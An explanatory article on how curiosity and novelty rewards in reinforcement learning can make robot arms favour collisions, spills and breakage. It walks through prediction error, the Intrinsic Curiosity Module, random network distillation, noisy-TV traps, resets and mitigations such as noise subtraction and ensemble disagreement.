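# How curiosity and novelty rewards draw robots toward hazardous interactions

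## Curiosity rewards, physical hazards and language-model task proposers: the basics

A curiosity reward is a score that a learning machine computes from its own experience, such as how surprising or unfamiliar an event was. Training pushes the machine to seek higher scores. Robotics researchers use these rewards so that a robot can practise without a person setting a goal for every attempt. On a physical robot, surprising and unfamiliar events include collisions, spills and breakages, and a reward for surprise may score these highly. Some designers now let large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text, suggest what a robot should practise. A model asked for new or interesting tasks might tend to suggest ones that cause the same events.

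### A robot arm, a cup, a knife and some water

Consider a robot arm fixed to a table that holds a cup, a knife and a jug of water. No one has assigned it a task. Its policy is the rule that turns what the camera and joint sensors record into the next movement. After each movement the system computes a reward, a single number, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy so that the rewards add up to as much as possible. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, writes the objective as

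J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ]

where π is the policy, rₜ the reward at time t, and γ a discount factor, at most 1, that makes later rewards count for less. E stands for the average over the courses of events that the policy produces. Because the objective is a sum over time, a policy can score well by passing through many unrewarded movements on the way to one that pays.

Exploration means trying movements whose results the system cannot yet predict, such as nudging a knife to find out whether it slides or spins. Many exploring systems also train a world model, which predicts the next observation from the current one and an action, such as where a cup will end up after a push. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, defined curiosity as the desire to improve such a model.

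Belikov defines an intrinsic reward as one that depends only on what the learner observes during its lifetime. Schmidhuber (2005), in *Self-Motivated Development Through Rewards for Predictor Errors / Improvements*, splits the total reward into an external part and an internal part, which a designer can add together. His example of a negative external reward is pain from bumping into a wall. He then focuses on the case where the external part is always zero, and explicitly sets aside the possibility that "curiosity may kill the cat". In that case, the total reward for the arm at the table includes no penalty for breaking a cup.

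Practice also needs resets. Once the cup lies on its side, someone or something has to stand it up before the arm can practise lifting it again. According to *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (2021), resets in ordinary research set-ups happen every 100 to 1,000 steps, or typically a few seconds to a few minutes of operation. A robot can do some of the resetting itself. Telrandhe and Sharma (2026), in *Practice Is Not Free*, built a small 3D-printed arm with one policy that places a cube in a tray and another that takes it out. Each task resets the other, so a person steps in only when the cube lands out of reach.

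A curriculum is the order in which a system practises its tasks, and it is self-generated when the system chooses that order. For example, a robot at a table might practise pushing a cup, then lifting it, then pouring from it. A task proposer is a language model, or a vision-language model that also reads images, that suggests the next task. In FIND, a 2026 system described by Telrandhe and Sharma, a vision-language model picks practice tasks and favours those with low recent success.

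### What more practice can and cannot teach

If the jug is opaque, the world model cannot predict its weight before the first lift, but it can after a few lifts. This uncertainty is reducible (or epistemic), because more data removes it. If the arm knocks the jug over, the drops scatter differently each time. After a hundred spills, the model could predict roughly how large the puddle will be, but not where each drop will land. The uncertainty about where the drops land is irreducible (or aleatoric).

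Prediction error does not distinguish learnable events from noise, as *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) points out. A learner rewarded for error can therefore stay with a source of randomness indefinitely, which researchers call the noisy-TV problem. Whether a hazard counts as noise also depends partly on the robot that meets it. Schmidhuber noted in 2005 that errors can stay high because the predictor lacks computing power, even when the event follows a rule. A better camera or a larger model might therefore make part of a spill predictable.

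### The signals

*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) sorts 24 intrinsic objectives by the quantity each uses to value experience: predictions, the distribution of visited states, or the link between a learner's choices and their outcomes. The five signals below bear most directly on hazards.

| Signal | What it measures | What could score highly at the table |
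|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | The gap between what the world model predicted and what the sensors then recorded | A push that tips the cup when the model predicted a slide |
| Learning progress | How fast the model's errors fall, or a skill's success rate rises, with practice | Lifting the jug, for as long as each lift improves the next |
| Novelty | How rare or how different a state, outcome or task is, compared with a record of past ones | Holding the gripper over a corner of the table that it has never visited |
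| Scene change | How much the surroundings differ before and after an action | Sweeping the cup and the knife across the table |
| Language-model judgement | A language model's verdict on which task is worth trying next | "Pour water into the cup" |

Novelty differs from prediction error, though the two are easy to confuse. Moving an empty gripper to an unvisited corner is novel, but a decent world model can predict the result. Keller and colleagues likewise note that rewards for sparsely visited states encourage wide coverage even where the robot could already predict what it will find. In the psychology research reviewed in Wu's *Computational Curiosity* (2015), a stimulus is less novel the more often and the more recently a person has encountered it, and the more it resembles earlier stimuli. Surprise requires an expectation that the outcome contradicts.

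Language-model judgement doesn't fit the definition of an intrinsic reward well, because it is based on text that people wrote rather than on the robot's own experience. The table includes it because it serves the same purpose as the other signals, which is to decide what the robot tries next. It also draws on what people have written about hazards such as knives, which the other signals lack.

Schmidhuber first proposed rewarding a controller whenever its world model mispredicted. He dates the idea to 1990 and published it as *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (1991). By the end of 1991 he was rewarding improvement in prediction instead of error, because he saw that the first version would dwell on whatever is inherently unpredictable. Barto and Singh, and separately Kaplan and Oudeyer, developed variants in the mid-2000s. Deep-learning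 versions include random network distillation (2019), which rewards errors in predicting the output of a fixed random network, and Plan2Explore (2020), which trains its exploration inside a learned world model. In 2023 a language-model agent called Voyager built a library of skills, written as program code, through open-ended exploration of a game, and by 2026 systems such as FIND were choosing practice tasks for robots. Plain prediction error is still in use. When Keller and colleagues ran their 24 objectives in a common framework, entirely in simulation, prediction error did very well in a survival-and-crafting game where several more elaborate objectives did no better than random exploration.

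### Four kinds of hazard

A hazardous interaction is contact or another event that is likely to injure a person or damage the robot, an object or the surroundings. It helps to sort these interactions by who or what they harm and whether the harm can be remedied.

Wear and damage to the robot come with all practice, even when it succeeds. *The Open Ant* (2026) presents a walking robot for learning research whose motors, gearboxes and structural parts must tolerate the wear that random exploration causes. Telrandhe and Sharma's arm travelled about 7,700 degrees, summed over all joints, for each success under the better of two scheduling rules. They use this number as a rough stand-in for wear but have not yet tied it to motor current or temperature. They also had to re-seat the arm's wrist link after the first two of five ten-minute sessions. Practice can also overload a robot suddenly. In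 *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026), Huang, Zhang and colleagues let a language-model coding agent write and revise control programs for real robots. One of the robots overloaded its wrist and stopped when it lifted a bucket from a squat.

Damage to objects covers the cup, the table and anything else within reach. In the same experiments, a mobile robot hit a cabinet with the rear of its base while turning on the spot, and a second robot hit a camera with its elbow, after which the camera needed recalibrating.

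A robot can enter states it cannot undo, even when nothing breaks. The usual example, given in *When to Ask for Help* (2022), is an arm that has pushed an object off the table. An intact plastic cup on the floor is as useless for practice as a shattered one, because the arm has no way to bring it back. In *CRONOS* (2026), a benchmark for manipulation without regular resets, a robot stuck in such a state cannot complete its task and collects zero reward until someone intervenes. Teaching the robot to reset the scene itself only partly helps, since robots in the benchmark could still enter unrecoverable states while training on the reset tasks. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) warns that curiosity can also make restoring the scene slower or less reliable if the robot treats every abnormal state as another opportunity to explore.

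Injury to people is the most serious of the four, and the robot-learning literature covers it least. Experimenters mostly keep people away from learning robots or keep the robot in a simulator. *SafeExplorer* (2026), which reduces falls while a simulated four-legged robot learns, involved no experiments that could affect bystanders. It states that complete safety also needs hardware safety mechanisms, human supervision, emergency stops and formal validation. Irreversible states increase people's exposure because each one brings a person within the robot's reach. In one of Telrandhe and Sharma's sessions, the arm began two attempts while someone was still moving the cube by hand. They discarded both attempts as invalid data. A hobby arm handling a cube could do little harm, but the same timing with an industrial arm and a knife would be a safety incident.

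One event can involve several kinds of hazard at once. If a robot arm sweeps a jug of water off a table, the jug may crack or land out of the robot's reach, and the water may wet the robot's electronics and leave the floor slippery for the person who comes to help.

### Accidents and preferences

The claim that curiosity endangers robots can mean that any exploration leads to accidents, because a robot that tries movements whose effects it can't predict will sometimes break something, whatever reward it follows. It can also mean that some objectives give more reward in the states where accidents happen, so a robot that gets better at collecting its reward also gets better at finding hazards.

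Robots clearly have accidents even when they don't choose their own tasks. Huang and colleagues gave their robots assigned tasks, such as tidying a room or opening an air fryer, and the robots still hit a cabinet and a camera. Telrandhe and Sharma's policies came from human demonstrations and did not change during the measured sessions, yet cubes still ended up out of reach, which accounted for most of the extra human time under one of the two scheduling rules. Such accidents should become rarer with experience, and there are signs of this. After the cabinet collision, Huang and colleagues' coding agent checked the area that the base would sweep in every movement. After the camera collision, it declined to pick up a banana because its forearm would have passed within about a centimetre of the camera.

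The second claim is stronger and needs different evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that an arm moving at random tips the cup five times an hour and an arm with a curiosity reward tips it thirty times. The curious arm may prefer tipping, or it may simply touch objects more often and tip more cups as a by-product. A cleaner test is to check whether tipping the cup earns more reward than pushing it gently, and whether the gap persists after the robot has seen many cups tip. A preference that fades within a dozen spills is a nuisance, but a lasting one would call for a different reward or a hard constraint.

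An ordinary task reward can leave a robot indifferent to damage. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) imagine a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room and knocks over a vase on the way. An objective that covers one aspect of the environment is implicitly indifferent to the rest. A reward for surprise could go further and reward the breakage itself. But not all intrinsic objectives encourage damage. Empowerment rewards a learner for having many distinguishable outcomes within its control, and Amodei and colleagues note that learners trained on it have avoided walls.

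### Why purposeful exploration can be worse than random movement

The simplest exploration methods occasionally choose an action at random. Amodei and colleagues observe that these methods make no attempt to avoid danger. They add that strategies that follow a coherent plan over long periods might do even more damage, because a bad plan pursued consistently can be "more insidious than mere random actions".

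Suppose the arm holds the cup 30 centimetres from the edge of the table and repeatedly moves it one centimetre left or right at random. After 100 moves, the cup will typically be about 10 centimetres from where it started, because the typical distance grows only with the square root of the number of moves. If every move goes toward the edge, the cup reaches it after 30 moves and then falls. Many of the worst outcomes at the table require a directed sequence of moves, such as grasping the knife, lifting it and carrying it over to the jug, and random movement almost never completes one.

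The argument does not mention curiosity, but it applies fairly strongly to curiosity rewards. Reinforcement learning on an intrinsic reward maximises a sum over time, which produces long purposeful sequences of actions. In the framework that Keller and colleagues use, the exploration policy trains on imagined trajectories inside the world model. If the reward ranks a spill highly, the policy can therefore learn a route to it before the robot has made the trip.

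Amodei and colleagues suggest that purposeful exploration may be more dangerous than random exploration, but they report no measurements. A policy that plans ahead can also plan around hazards such as the edge of a table. They stress that a little prior knowledge is often enough to tell which actions are dangerous, for example that buying a book about tigers is safer than buying a tiger. Which kind of exploration is worse may also depend on the hazard. Purposeful exploration looks worse when the hazard is a state the robot cannot undo, such as a cup on the floor, but random exploration may well wear out motors and gearboxes faster. *The Open Ant* tells designers to build for random exploration.

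## Prediction-error rewards and the appeal of contact and breakage

A robot that can plan how to cause a spill will do so only if its reward ranks the spill highly. Under prediction-error curiosity, the reward at every step of practice depends on how far the result differs from the world model's prediction. In an invented example, a cup stands 30 centimetres along the table and the arm is about to push it two centimetres further, so the model predicts that the cup will end up at 32. After the push, the camera records the cup's position, and the system squares the difference between prediction and result to get the reward. The reward is 1 if the cup stops at 31, but 169 if the gripper catches the rim and the cup topples and rolls to 45.

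The system then updates the world model to predict the same result better next time, and adjusts the policy to make well-rewarded actions more likely. The robot topples more cups under the new policy, but each toppled cup gives the model another example to learn from, which lowers the reward for the next one. How long the toppling lasts depends on whether the model or the policy learns faster.

In some designs, the policy trains partly on rewards for surprises that the world model has already learned to predict. *Is Curiosity All You Need?* (Groth, Wulfmeier and colleagues, 2021) describes one such system, SelMo. It assigns each recorded attempt a reward when the world model trains on it and does not update that reward as the model improves.

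### The Intrinsic Curiosity Module

Predicting raw camera images is a poor basis for a curiosity reward. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) give the example of leaves moving in a breeze, which can trap a curious agent in the noisy-TV problem even though they don't affect it. They argue that a good reward should respond to things the agent controls and things that can affect it, such as another vehicle, and ignore everything else.

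Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) makes its predictions in a space of learned features, φ(s), which is a list of numbers computed from the image s. A network learns the features by solving an inverse-dynamics problem. It receives the images from before and after a movement and has to name the action a that came between them:

âₜ = g(sₜ, sₜ₊₁)

Details that help to identify the action stay in the features, and leaves in a breeze do not help. A forward model then predicts the next features from the current ones and the action:

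φ̂(sₜ₊₁) = f(φ(sₜ), aₜ)

The intrinsic reward is the squared size of the forward model's error, scaled by a constant η:

rₜ = (η/2) ‖φ̂(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ₊₁)‖²

Training reduces a weighted sum of the inverse and forward errors (0.8 and 0.2 in the experiments) while the policy learns to increase the reward. The filter worked in a 3D maze game. When Pathak and colleagues filled 40 per cent of the view with white noise, the ICM agent still achieved a perfect score, while a version that predicted pixels did much worse.

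Breakage can pass through this filter. If the arm knocks a cup and it shatters, the shattering is an effect of the robot's own action, which the reward should respond to. But the features could also leave out the cup, because the inverse model may only need to see the arm to work out which movement it made. The robot would then earn little for moving the cup or breaking it. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) raises a similar concern, that inverse-dynamics features may omit important things that the agent cannot immediately affect. How strongly ICM draws a robot to breakable objects therefore depends on what its features capture, which a designer can't determine from the formula.

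### Random network distillation

Random network distillation (RND) does not predict the consequences of actions at all. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, start with a neural network f whose weights are random and never change. It turns an observation x into a list of numbers with no particular meaning. A second network, f̂, trains to reproduce those numbers on the observations that the agent has collected. Its remaining error is the reward:

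i(x) = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The prediction error is small for observations that resemble the training data and larger for unfamiliar ones. To check this, Burda and colleagues trained a predictor on images of handwritten zeros mixed with a varying number of images of another digit. Its error on new images of that other digit fell as the number of training examples of it increased.

RND scores the observation regardless of how the robot reached it. For the arm at the table, ICM would mainly reward the moment when the cup breaks, and RND the sight of the pieces. Because the pieces lie differently each time, later breakages would probably continue to produce some reward until the predictor learned what broken cups look like in general. Researchers are still studying how fast such bonuses fade. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) draws the target's output from a normal distribution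 to make the bonus more consistent, which also makes it possible to calculate how the rewards converge. The calculation assumes that the targets for different states are independent, though the paper acknowledges that similar states may have similar targets. Two spills from the same jug would be similar states.

### Why contact scores highly

In the RND paper, Burda and colleagues trace prediction error to four causes: few similar training examples, randomness, a model that lacks the information or capacity it needs, and training that fails to find the best available model. RND's design avoids error from randomness and model limits. All four causes can produce error in a forward model such as ICM's, and several can occur at once during contact.

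The simplest reason that contact and breakage produce large prediction errors is that the robot has few examples of them. A robot that spends most of its time moving through free space may record thousands of ordinary movements for every collision, and it has no record of a breakage until the first one happens.

Motion also changes abruptly at impact. In free space, an arm moves smoothly, so a model trained on small and large movements can estimate the result of a medium one. A collision reverses or stops a movement within milliseconds. The simulated arm in SelMo receives only 20 commands a second, so a gripper travelling at half a metre per second covers 2.5 centimetres between observations. The whole collision can happen in that interval, in which case the model has to predict the aftermath without any sensor record of the impact.

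Small differences in action can also produce large differences in outcome. A slow push slides a cup if it lands low on the side and tips it if it lands high. The changeover height is the cup's base radius divided by the friction coefficient, so for a radius of 4 centimetres and a coefficient of 0.5 it is 8 centimetres. A robot whose camera locates the gripper only to within half a centimetre cannot distinguish a push at 7.8 centimetres from one at 8.2, so for that robot the outcome is irreducible noise. If half of such pushes leave the cup upright at 0 degrees and half lay it flat at 90, the prediction with the smallest average squared error is 45 degrees, which is wrong by 45 degrees every time.

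All of this applies to contact in general. Breakage adds an outcome for which the model has no precedent, since one object becomes many. Whether breakage also earns more than a hard shove depends on the form of the reward. If the reward is the squared error, it has no upper limit, and an error ten times larger earns a hundred times as much. SelMo passes the squared error through a function that levels off at 1. With its settings, a squared error of 0.2 already earns 0.96, and one of 2 earns practically 1. A robot with this reward would gain almost nothing by breaking an object rather than shoving it hard. Groth and colleagues chose the limit to keep policy learning stable, but a designer could also use it to limit the extra reward for breakage.

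### Object-seeking and short-lived behaviours in simulation

In experiments from 2018 and 2021, curious learners turned to objects without being told to. In *Learning to Play With Intrinsically-Motivated, Self-Aware Agents* (2018), Haber, Mrowca and colleagues put a simulated agent, a sphere with a camera, in a ten-metre-square room with one or two plain shapes, such as cones and cylinders. The agent had a world model and a second network that learned to forecast the model's errors, and it favoured the actions for which it forecast the largest errors. At first it mostly moved itself around and rarely interacted with objects, and the errors fell as the model learned how the agent's own movements changed the view. The errors then rose again because the agent had begun to spend its time on objects, which were much harder to predict. For one version of the curious agent, object interactions rose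 to about 60 per cent of all frames. Agents that acted at random showed a much smaller increase or none.

That result supports the claim that objects attract a prediction-error learner, but it is weaker evidence about impact. The agent applied forces to objects from up to two metres away without touching them, and a frame counted as play if an object was in view and within that range. Haber and colleagues measured emergent behaviour, prediction accuracy and performance on visual tasks, none of which shows the force of collisions.

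They did identify a problem that matters for real arms. If an agent presses an object straight into the floor, the object does not move, so the images don't show how hard the agent pressed, and an inverse model will keep getting the force wrong. An agent rewarded for the inverse model's errors, as the one in the 60 per cent result was, could therefore earn reward by pressing hard on something immovable. On a physical arm, this would load the wrist and gearboxes without any movement visible to a camera.

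Groth and colleagues ran SelMo on a simulated Jaco arm with two cubes in a bin with sloping walls. The run lasted 100,000 episodes of 20 seconds each, or about 23 days of continuous practice, and the only reward was prediction error. The arm soon began pushing both cubes. It then learned to push them up the walls, which made them easier to pick up, and by about 25,000 episodes it could lift a cube without the slope. Groth and colleagues suggest that lifting reinforced itself because the model could now also be wrong about the cube's height. After about 40,000 episodes, the arm was deliberately carrying cubes out of the workspace. Later it balanced them on their edges and corners, and after 80,000 episodes it began to move both at once.

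DeepMind's web summary of the work, *Is Curiosity All You Need?*, explains why the behaviours come and go. As the arm keeps lifting the red cube, the reward for lifting shrinks, and training shifts the policy to a behaviour that brings a higher reward, such as moving the cube outside the workspace, which overwrites the lifting. By this account, a tendency to break cups would fade too.

This is less reassuring given the timescale. The arm lifted a cube persistently from about episode 20,000 to episode 35,000, or more than 80 hours of practice, and few laboratories could keep replacing broken cups for that long. The carrying phase also depended on the simulator, where a new episode began every 20 seconds and presumably put the cubes back within reach.

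### Do curious agents avoid destruction?

Evidence from video games suggests that curiosity can also lead an agent to avoid danger. Pathak and colleagues trained an agent on the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* with curiosity as its only reward. The agent learned to dodge enemies and avoid fatal events without being rewarded for either, and it crossed more than 30 per cent of the level. Pathak and colleagues suggest that an agent that dies early sees only a small part of the game and soon runs out of surprises.

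A simpler explanation is that death ended the episode. If every step brings some positive reward, an agent will try to stay alive whatever the reward measures. In the large-scale study, Burda and colleagues note that a flat reward of 1 per step is enough for a high score in the Atari game *Breakout*. The same effect appeared in SelMo's simulated humanoid robot. The simulation stopped whenever the robot's hip tilted more than 15 degrees, and the robot spent about its first 2,000 episodes learning to balance.

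The large-scale study therefore removed the end-of-episode signal in its 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari games, so that the sum of future rewards continued through a death and into the next life. Death became an ordinary transition, "to be avoided only if it is boring". Burda and colleagues report that agents still avoided dying, because it returned them to the start of the game, which they had seen many times and could predict well.

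The best argument that curiosity discourages disaster comes from *Breakout*, but it is a narrow one. In the game, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and each brick disappears when hit. A partly demolished wall keeps producing new patterns, while losing the last life restores the familiar full wall. The curious agent kept destroying bricks and stayed alive to avoid that reset.

RND agents came closer to seeking danger. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game full of deadly obstacles, the bonus spiked when the agent lost a life and when it narrowly escaped an enemy. Once an agent had collected all the game rewards it could reliably get, it often kept interacting with hazards. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, slipped between laser gates and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues think this may happen because such states are hard to reach and so remain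 rare in the agent's experience. An agent can repeat near misses like the skull jump harmlessly in a game, but a robot that repeated near misses with a knife would eventually hit something.

### What a reset does to the total

Whether the argument from games applies to a robot arm at a table depends mostly on resets. In an example with invented numbers, an arm has a discount factor of 0.9 and its rewards stay fixed, which is roughly right early in training, before the model has learned much. Pushing a cup gently earns 0.5 at every step. Breaking it earns 4, and the arm earns nothing more until someone provides another cup.

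| What the arm does | Discounted total |
|---|---|
| Pushes the cup gently for ever | 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5 |
| Breaks the cup once, with no replacement | 4 |
| Breaks a cup every five steps, as a person replaces it | 4 / (1 − 0.9⁵) ≈ 9.8 |

If a broken cup is not replaced, gentle pushing earns more reward than breaking the cup. Pushing n times and then breaking it also earns less, with a total of 5 − 0.9ⁿ compared with 5 for pushing alone. The arm therefore has a reason to keep its cup intact, just as the game agents had a reason to stay alive. Breaking earns more than pushing if the cup is replaced every 15 steps or sooner, and nearly twice as much if it is replaced every five.

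A reset usually leaves a game-playing agent further from its next reward than a robot working at a table. An agent that dies deep in *Montezuma's Revenge* has to go back through rooms it already knows before it reaches anything new. When a robot breaks a cup and the cup is replaced, the new one is already within the gripper's reach and can be broken with a single shove.

Training also measures time in steps rather than minutes. If experimenters pause the robot while they sweep up the pieces, a half-hour clean-up takes no steps and has no effect on what the policy learns. A reset every five steps is therefore plausible, but resets in ordinary research set-ups are much less frequent. With a replacement every 100 steps, breaking yields a total reward of only about 4, and pushing again yields more.

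Software settings matter as much as whether someone replaces the broken cups. If the algorithm stops summing rewards at each reset, a breakage is worth 4 however many replacements follow. In the RND paper, Burda and colleagues argue against stopping there. They give the example of a video game player attempting a tricky manoeuvre to reach a secret room, which an agent might be too cautious to try if its future rewards ended at "game over". When they trained agents on curiosity alone, those whose sum continued past a death explored more rooms. That setting makes sense for a game, but on a robot it means the value of breaking a cup includes the reward expected from its replacement.

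The protection from having no resets is also temporary. The model gets an example of pushing at every step, so pushing should become predictable long before breaking does. Once the reward for a push falls below 0.4, endless pushing is worth less than 4, and a single breakage is worth more even if no one ever replaces the cup. The RND agents that turned to skulls and lasers after exhausting the safer rewards fit this pattern. If someone replaces the cup every five steps, the reward for breaking it would have to fall from 4 to about 2 before pushing at 0.5 was worth more again.

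The value of breaking the cup also depends on what remains afterward. If the pieces stay within reach and pushing them earns 0.5 a step, breaking the cup is worth 4 + 0.9 × 5, or 8.5, even without a reset. Damage to the robot itself usually reduces later rewards. A snapped wrist ends every source of surprise until someone repairs it, so a learner that can predict the damage has some reason to avoid it. That reason disappears if the experimenters don't count time steps during repairs and the algorithm includes rewards from before and after a repair in the same sum.

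### Manipulation in a comparison of 24 objectives

Manipulation is a small part of Keller and colleagues' simulated comparison. A simulated Franka arm, a common research model, practises in a kitchen scene with a fixed workspace. The source task is moving a kettle, and two other tasks, operating a light switch and sliding a cabinet door, test whether the learned model transfers. After a million steps, the arm trained with RND succeeded every time on an additional microwave task. None of the 24 objectives led to success with a hinged cabinet, and only one led to any success with a burner. Keller and colleagues treat these results as descriptive and not as a precise ranking.

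The study measures only whether the scene ends in the required state, so a cabinet door that the arm slides gently counts the same as one it slams. It reports neither contact forces nor damage, and it leaves real robots and touch sensing to future work.

Elsewhere in the study, across nine settings in walking and a survival game, pretraining with plain prediction error raised later task scores by an average of 17.7 per cent of a fully task-trained agent's score, compared with 12.8 per cent for ICM and 20.1 per cent for RND. ICM's learned features brought no advantage in these settings, though Keller and colleagues caution that the methods differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to any one difference. Researchers who study force directly tend to add it to the reward. Groth and colleagues cite a study of dexterous manipulation in which curiosity about force penalties helped a learner develop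 a gentler grasp.

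## The noisy-TV problem and its physical counterparts

Most of the reward for toppling a cup fades as the world model trains on more toppled cups, but the part that comes from irreducible randomness never fades. That part causes the noisy-TV problem, named after a thought experiment about a curious agent in front of a screen of static.

### Why the reward stops above zero

In the large-scale study, Burda and colleagues define the curiosity reward as surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what then happened. An outcome that the model considered certain earns nothing, and an unlikely one earns a lot. Let p(x) be the true probability of each next state x after a given action, and q(x) the model's estimate of it. Averaged over many repetitions, the reward is

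E[r] = −Σ p(x) log q(x) = H(p) + D(p‖q)

The entropy of the next state, H(p) = −Σ p(x) log p(x), measures how widely the true outcomes spread. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(p‖q), measures how far the model's probabilities q are from the true probabilities p. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two match. Practice reduces D but has no effect on H. Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues (2023) point out in *Curiosity in Hindsight* that the reward therefore converges to the entropy of the next state, not to zero, even with infinite experience.

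Suppose a push at a certain height tips the cup half the time, and the model initially gives a 90 per cent probability that the cup will stay upright. With logarithms to base 2, the average reward starts at about 1.74 per push. After enough pushes, the model gives each outcome a probability of one half, and the average reward falls to 1 and stays there. The reward for a push that always slides the cup falls to 0. A policy that favours the higher reward will therefore keep pushing at the height that might tip the cup.

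Many systems use squared error instead of surprisal, so the floor is the variance of the next state, which is the average squared distance between the outcomes and their mean. This matters for hazards because two events with the same entropy can have very different variances. A status light that comes on half the time and a cup that falls half the time have the same entropy, but the falling cup changes far more of the camera image. With squared error on pixels, the robot keeps getting a much higher reward from the cup.

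### The television experiment

Burda and colleagues did not see the noisy-TV problem in their game experiments, so they built a test for it in a simulated nine-room maze. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and earned a reward of 1 for reaching it. It could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. Agents trained on that reward alone never found the goal. With a curiosity reward added, they typically learned to reach it every time.

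Burda and colleagues then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically with both the inverse-dynamics features used in ICM and the features of a fixed random network. Agents that trained for long enough sometimes learned to reach the goal consistently.

ICM had earlier coped with white noise, but the agent's actions did not affect that noise. In the maze, a new picture on the screen is evidence that the agent changed the channel, so features trained to identify actions probably retain the picture. The agent may have recovered partly because there was a reward at the goal. A robot practising without an assigned task would have no such reward to draw it away.

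Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, described a trap built into *Bank Heist*, an Atari game in which the player drives a getaway car through mazes, robs banks and can drop dynamite to destroy police cars. An agent trained only on curiosity kept driving in and out of the maze while dropping dynamite, because it could not predict where the banks would reappear or when the dynamite would explode. Its coverage of the maze fell sharply. This is fairly direct evidence that an agent can keep triggering a destructive event because the event is random.

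### Physical sources of noise

A robot encounters many sources of randomness that could have the same effect as the television, and some can do much more harm than others.

| Source | What stays unpredictable | Hazardous or distracting? |
|---|---|---|
| Splashing liquid | Where the drops land | Hazardous near electronics or on a floor where people walk |
| Shattering glass | Where the cracks run and the pieces go | Hazardous |
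| Tangling cable | How the loops fall and whether they knot | Distracting, unless the cable is live or catches the arm |
| Scattering grains, such as rice | Where each grain lands | Mostly distracting, though grains can get into joints |
| People moving nearby | Where they step next | Distracting to watch, hazardous to approach |
| Sensor noise | The small error in each reading | Distracting |

A source of noise attracts the robot more strongly when the robot can control its exposure to it. Jarrett and colleagues distinguish noise that is entirely random, noise that depends on the state and noise that depends on the action. Ordinary sensor noise is close to entirely random. It adds about the same reward to every action, so it gives the robot little reason to prefer one over another, although strong noise can drown out other signals. Splashing and shattering depend on the action because the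 robot causes them.

People could fall into either of the last two categories. If someone walks about on the far side of the room, the robot can collect reward harmlessly by pointing its camera at them. But if the person steps back in a different direction each time the arm swings towards them, the arm's movement triggers the noise, and a prediction-error reward would favour swinging at people. No experiment described here has tested this.

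A source also has to last to keep a robot occupied. The television in the maze never ran out of pictures, and a robot can flop a cable about for hours. But a glass shatters only once, and a spilled jug stays empty until someone refills it. The most hazardous sources in the table therefore need resets to keep producing reward, while the milder ones can occupy a robot indefinitely.

### Predictable events that look random

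Events that are predictable in principle can also trap a robot if its model is too weak or lacks information. In *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019) give the example of a robot arm handling a bunch of keys. The keys follow ordinary mechanics, but each key's movement is so hard to predict that a curious robot could keep playing with the bunch and ignore everything else on the table.

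When uncertainty comes from missing information, a sensor can remove it. Suppose the jug is opaque and is equally likely to be full or nearly empty, and that tilting it by 30 degrees pours water only if it is full. A robot with just a camera faces one bit of entropy at every tilt, and more practice will not reduce it. A force sensor in the wrist would reveal the weight as soon as the robot lifted the jug, reducing the entropy to zero. In this case, adding a cheap sensor would do more to stop the robot tilting jugs than changing its reward.

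### Predicting the noise and subtracting it

Mavor-Parker and colleagues train a network with two outputs, a prediction μ of the next observation and an estimate σ² of how much the observation will vary around it. For each number in the observation, the reward is

r = (x − μ)² − ησ²

where x is the value that the sensor recorded and η sets how much of the estimated noise to subtract. The training loss includes a charge for large values of σ², so the network cannot do well by labelling every error as noise. For a cup that ends up at 0 or 90 degrees with equal probability, a trained network would predict 45 degrees with a variance of 2,025. The squared error is also 2,025 every time, so with η at 1 the reward is zero.

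In a grid of rooms where one action filled about half of the agent's view with random values, an agent using noise subtraction visited about as many states with the noise as without it, whereas an agent rewarded for plain prediction error explored much less. Noise subtraction also outperformed ICM and RND in versions of *Super Mario Bros.* and *Space Invaders* where an extra action replaced the screen with a random photograph. Mavor-Parker and colleagues found that even RND remains vulnerable if the trap holds enough different images. Puddles could be such a trap, since no two look alike.

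### Ensemble disagreement

Pathak and colleagues avoid estimating the noise. They train five world models that start from different random settings, each on its own random sample of the robot's data. The reward is the variance of their predictions:

r = (1/k) Σᵢ ‖fᵢ(x, a) − f̄(x, a)‖²

where fᵢ is the prediction of model i, f̄ the average prediction and k the number of models. If an outcome is random but the robot has seen it often, every model learns to predict its mean, so the predictions agree and the reward disappears. Where data are scarce, the models have had nothing to pull them together and their predictions differ. In a maze with a channel-changing television, agents rewarded for disagreement learned faster than agents rewarded for prediction error.

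The formula does not contain the actual next state, so the system can compute the reward for an action before taking it. It can then adjust the policy directly from the models' predictions instead of by trial and error. This made learning fast enough for a real Sawyer arm with three objects on a table in front of it. After 700 interactions, about 67 per cent of the arm's actions touched objects that it had not trained on, compared with 17 per cent for random actions. A policy trained on prediction error reached 1 per cent, but it used a slower training method, so the reward may not explain the whole gap. Pathak and colleagues counted touches and did not report force or damage. A person replaced the objects after 100 interactions, or sooner if none remained in front of the robot.

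Disagreement between models does not always lead a robot to objects. *Batch Exploration with Examples for Scalable Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) tested it on a real Franka arm over a desk with a drawer. The movements that disagreement ranked highest did not involve the drawer, and the paper's own method interacted with the drawer about ten times as often as disagreement did. Jarrett and colleagues add that ensembles are hard to train at scale and that their models often agree too early. A robot whose models agreed too early would stop exploring a hazard without having learned anything about it.

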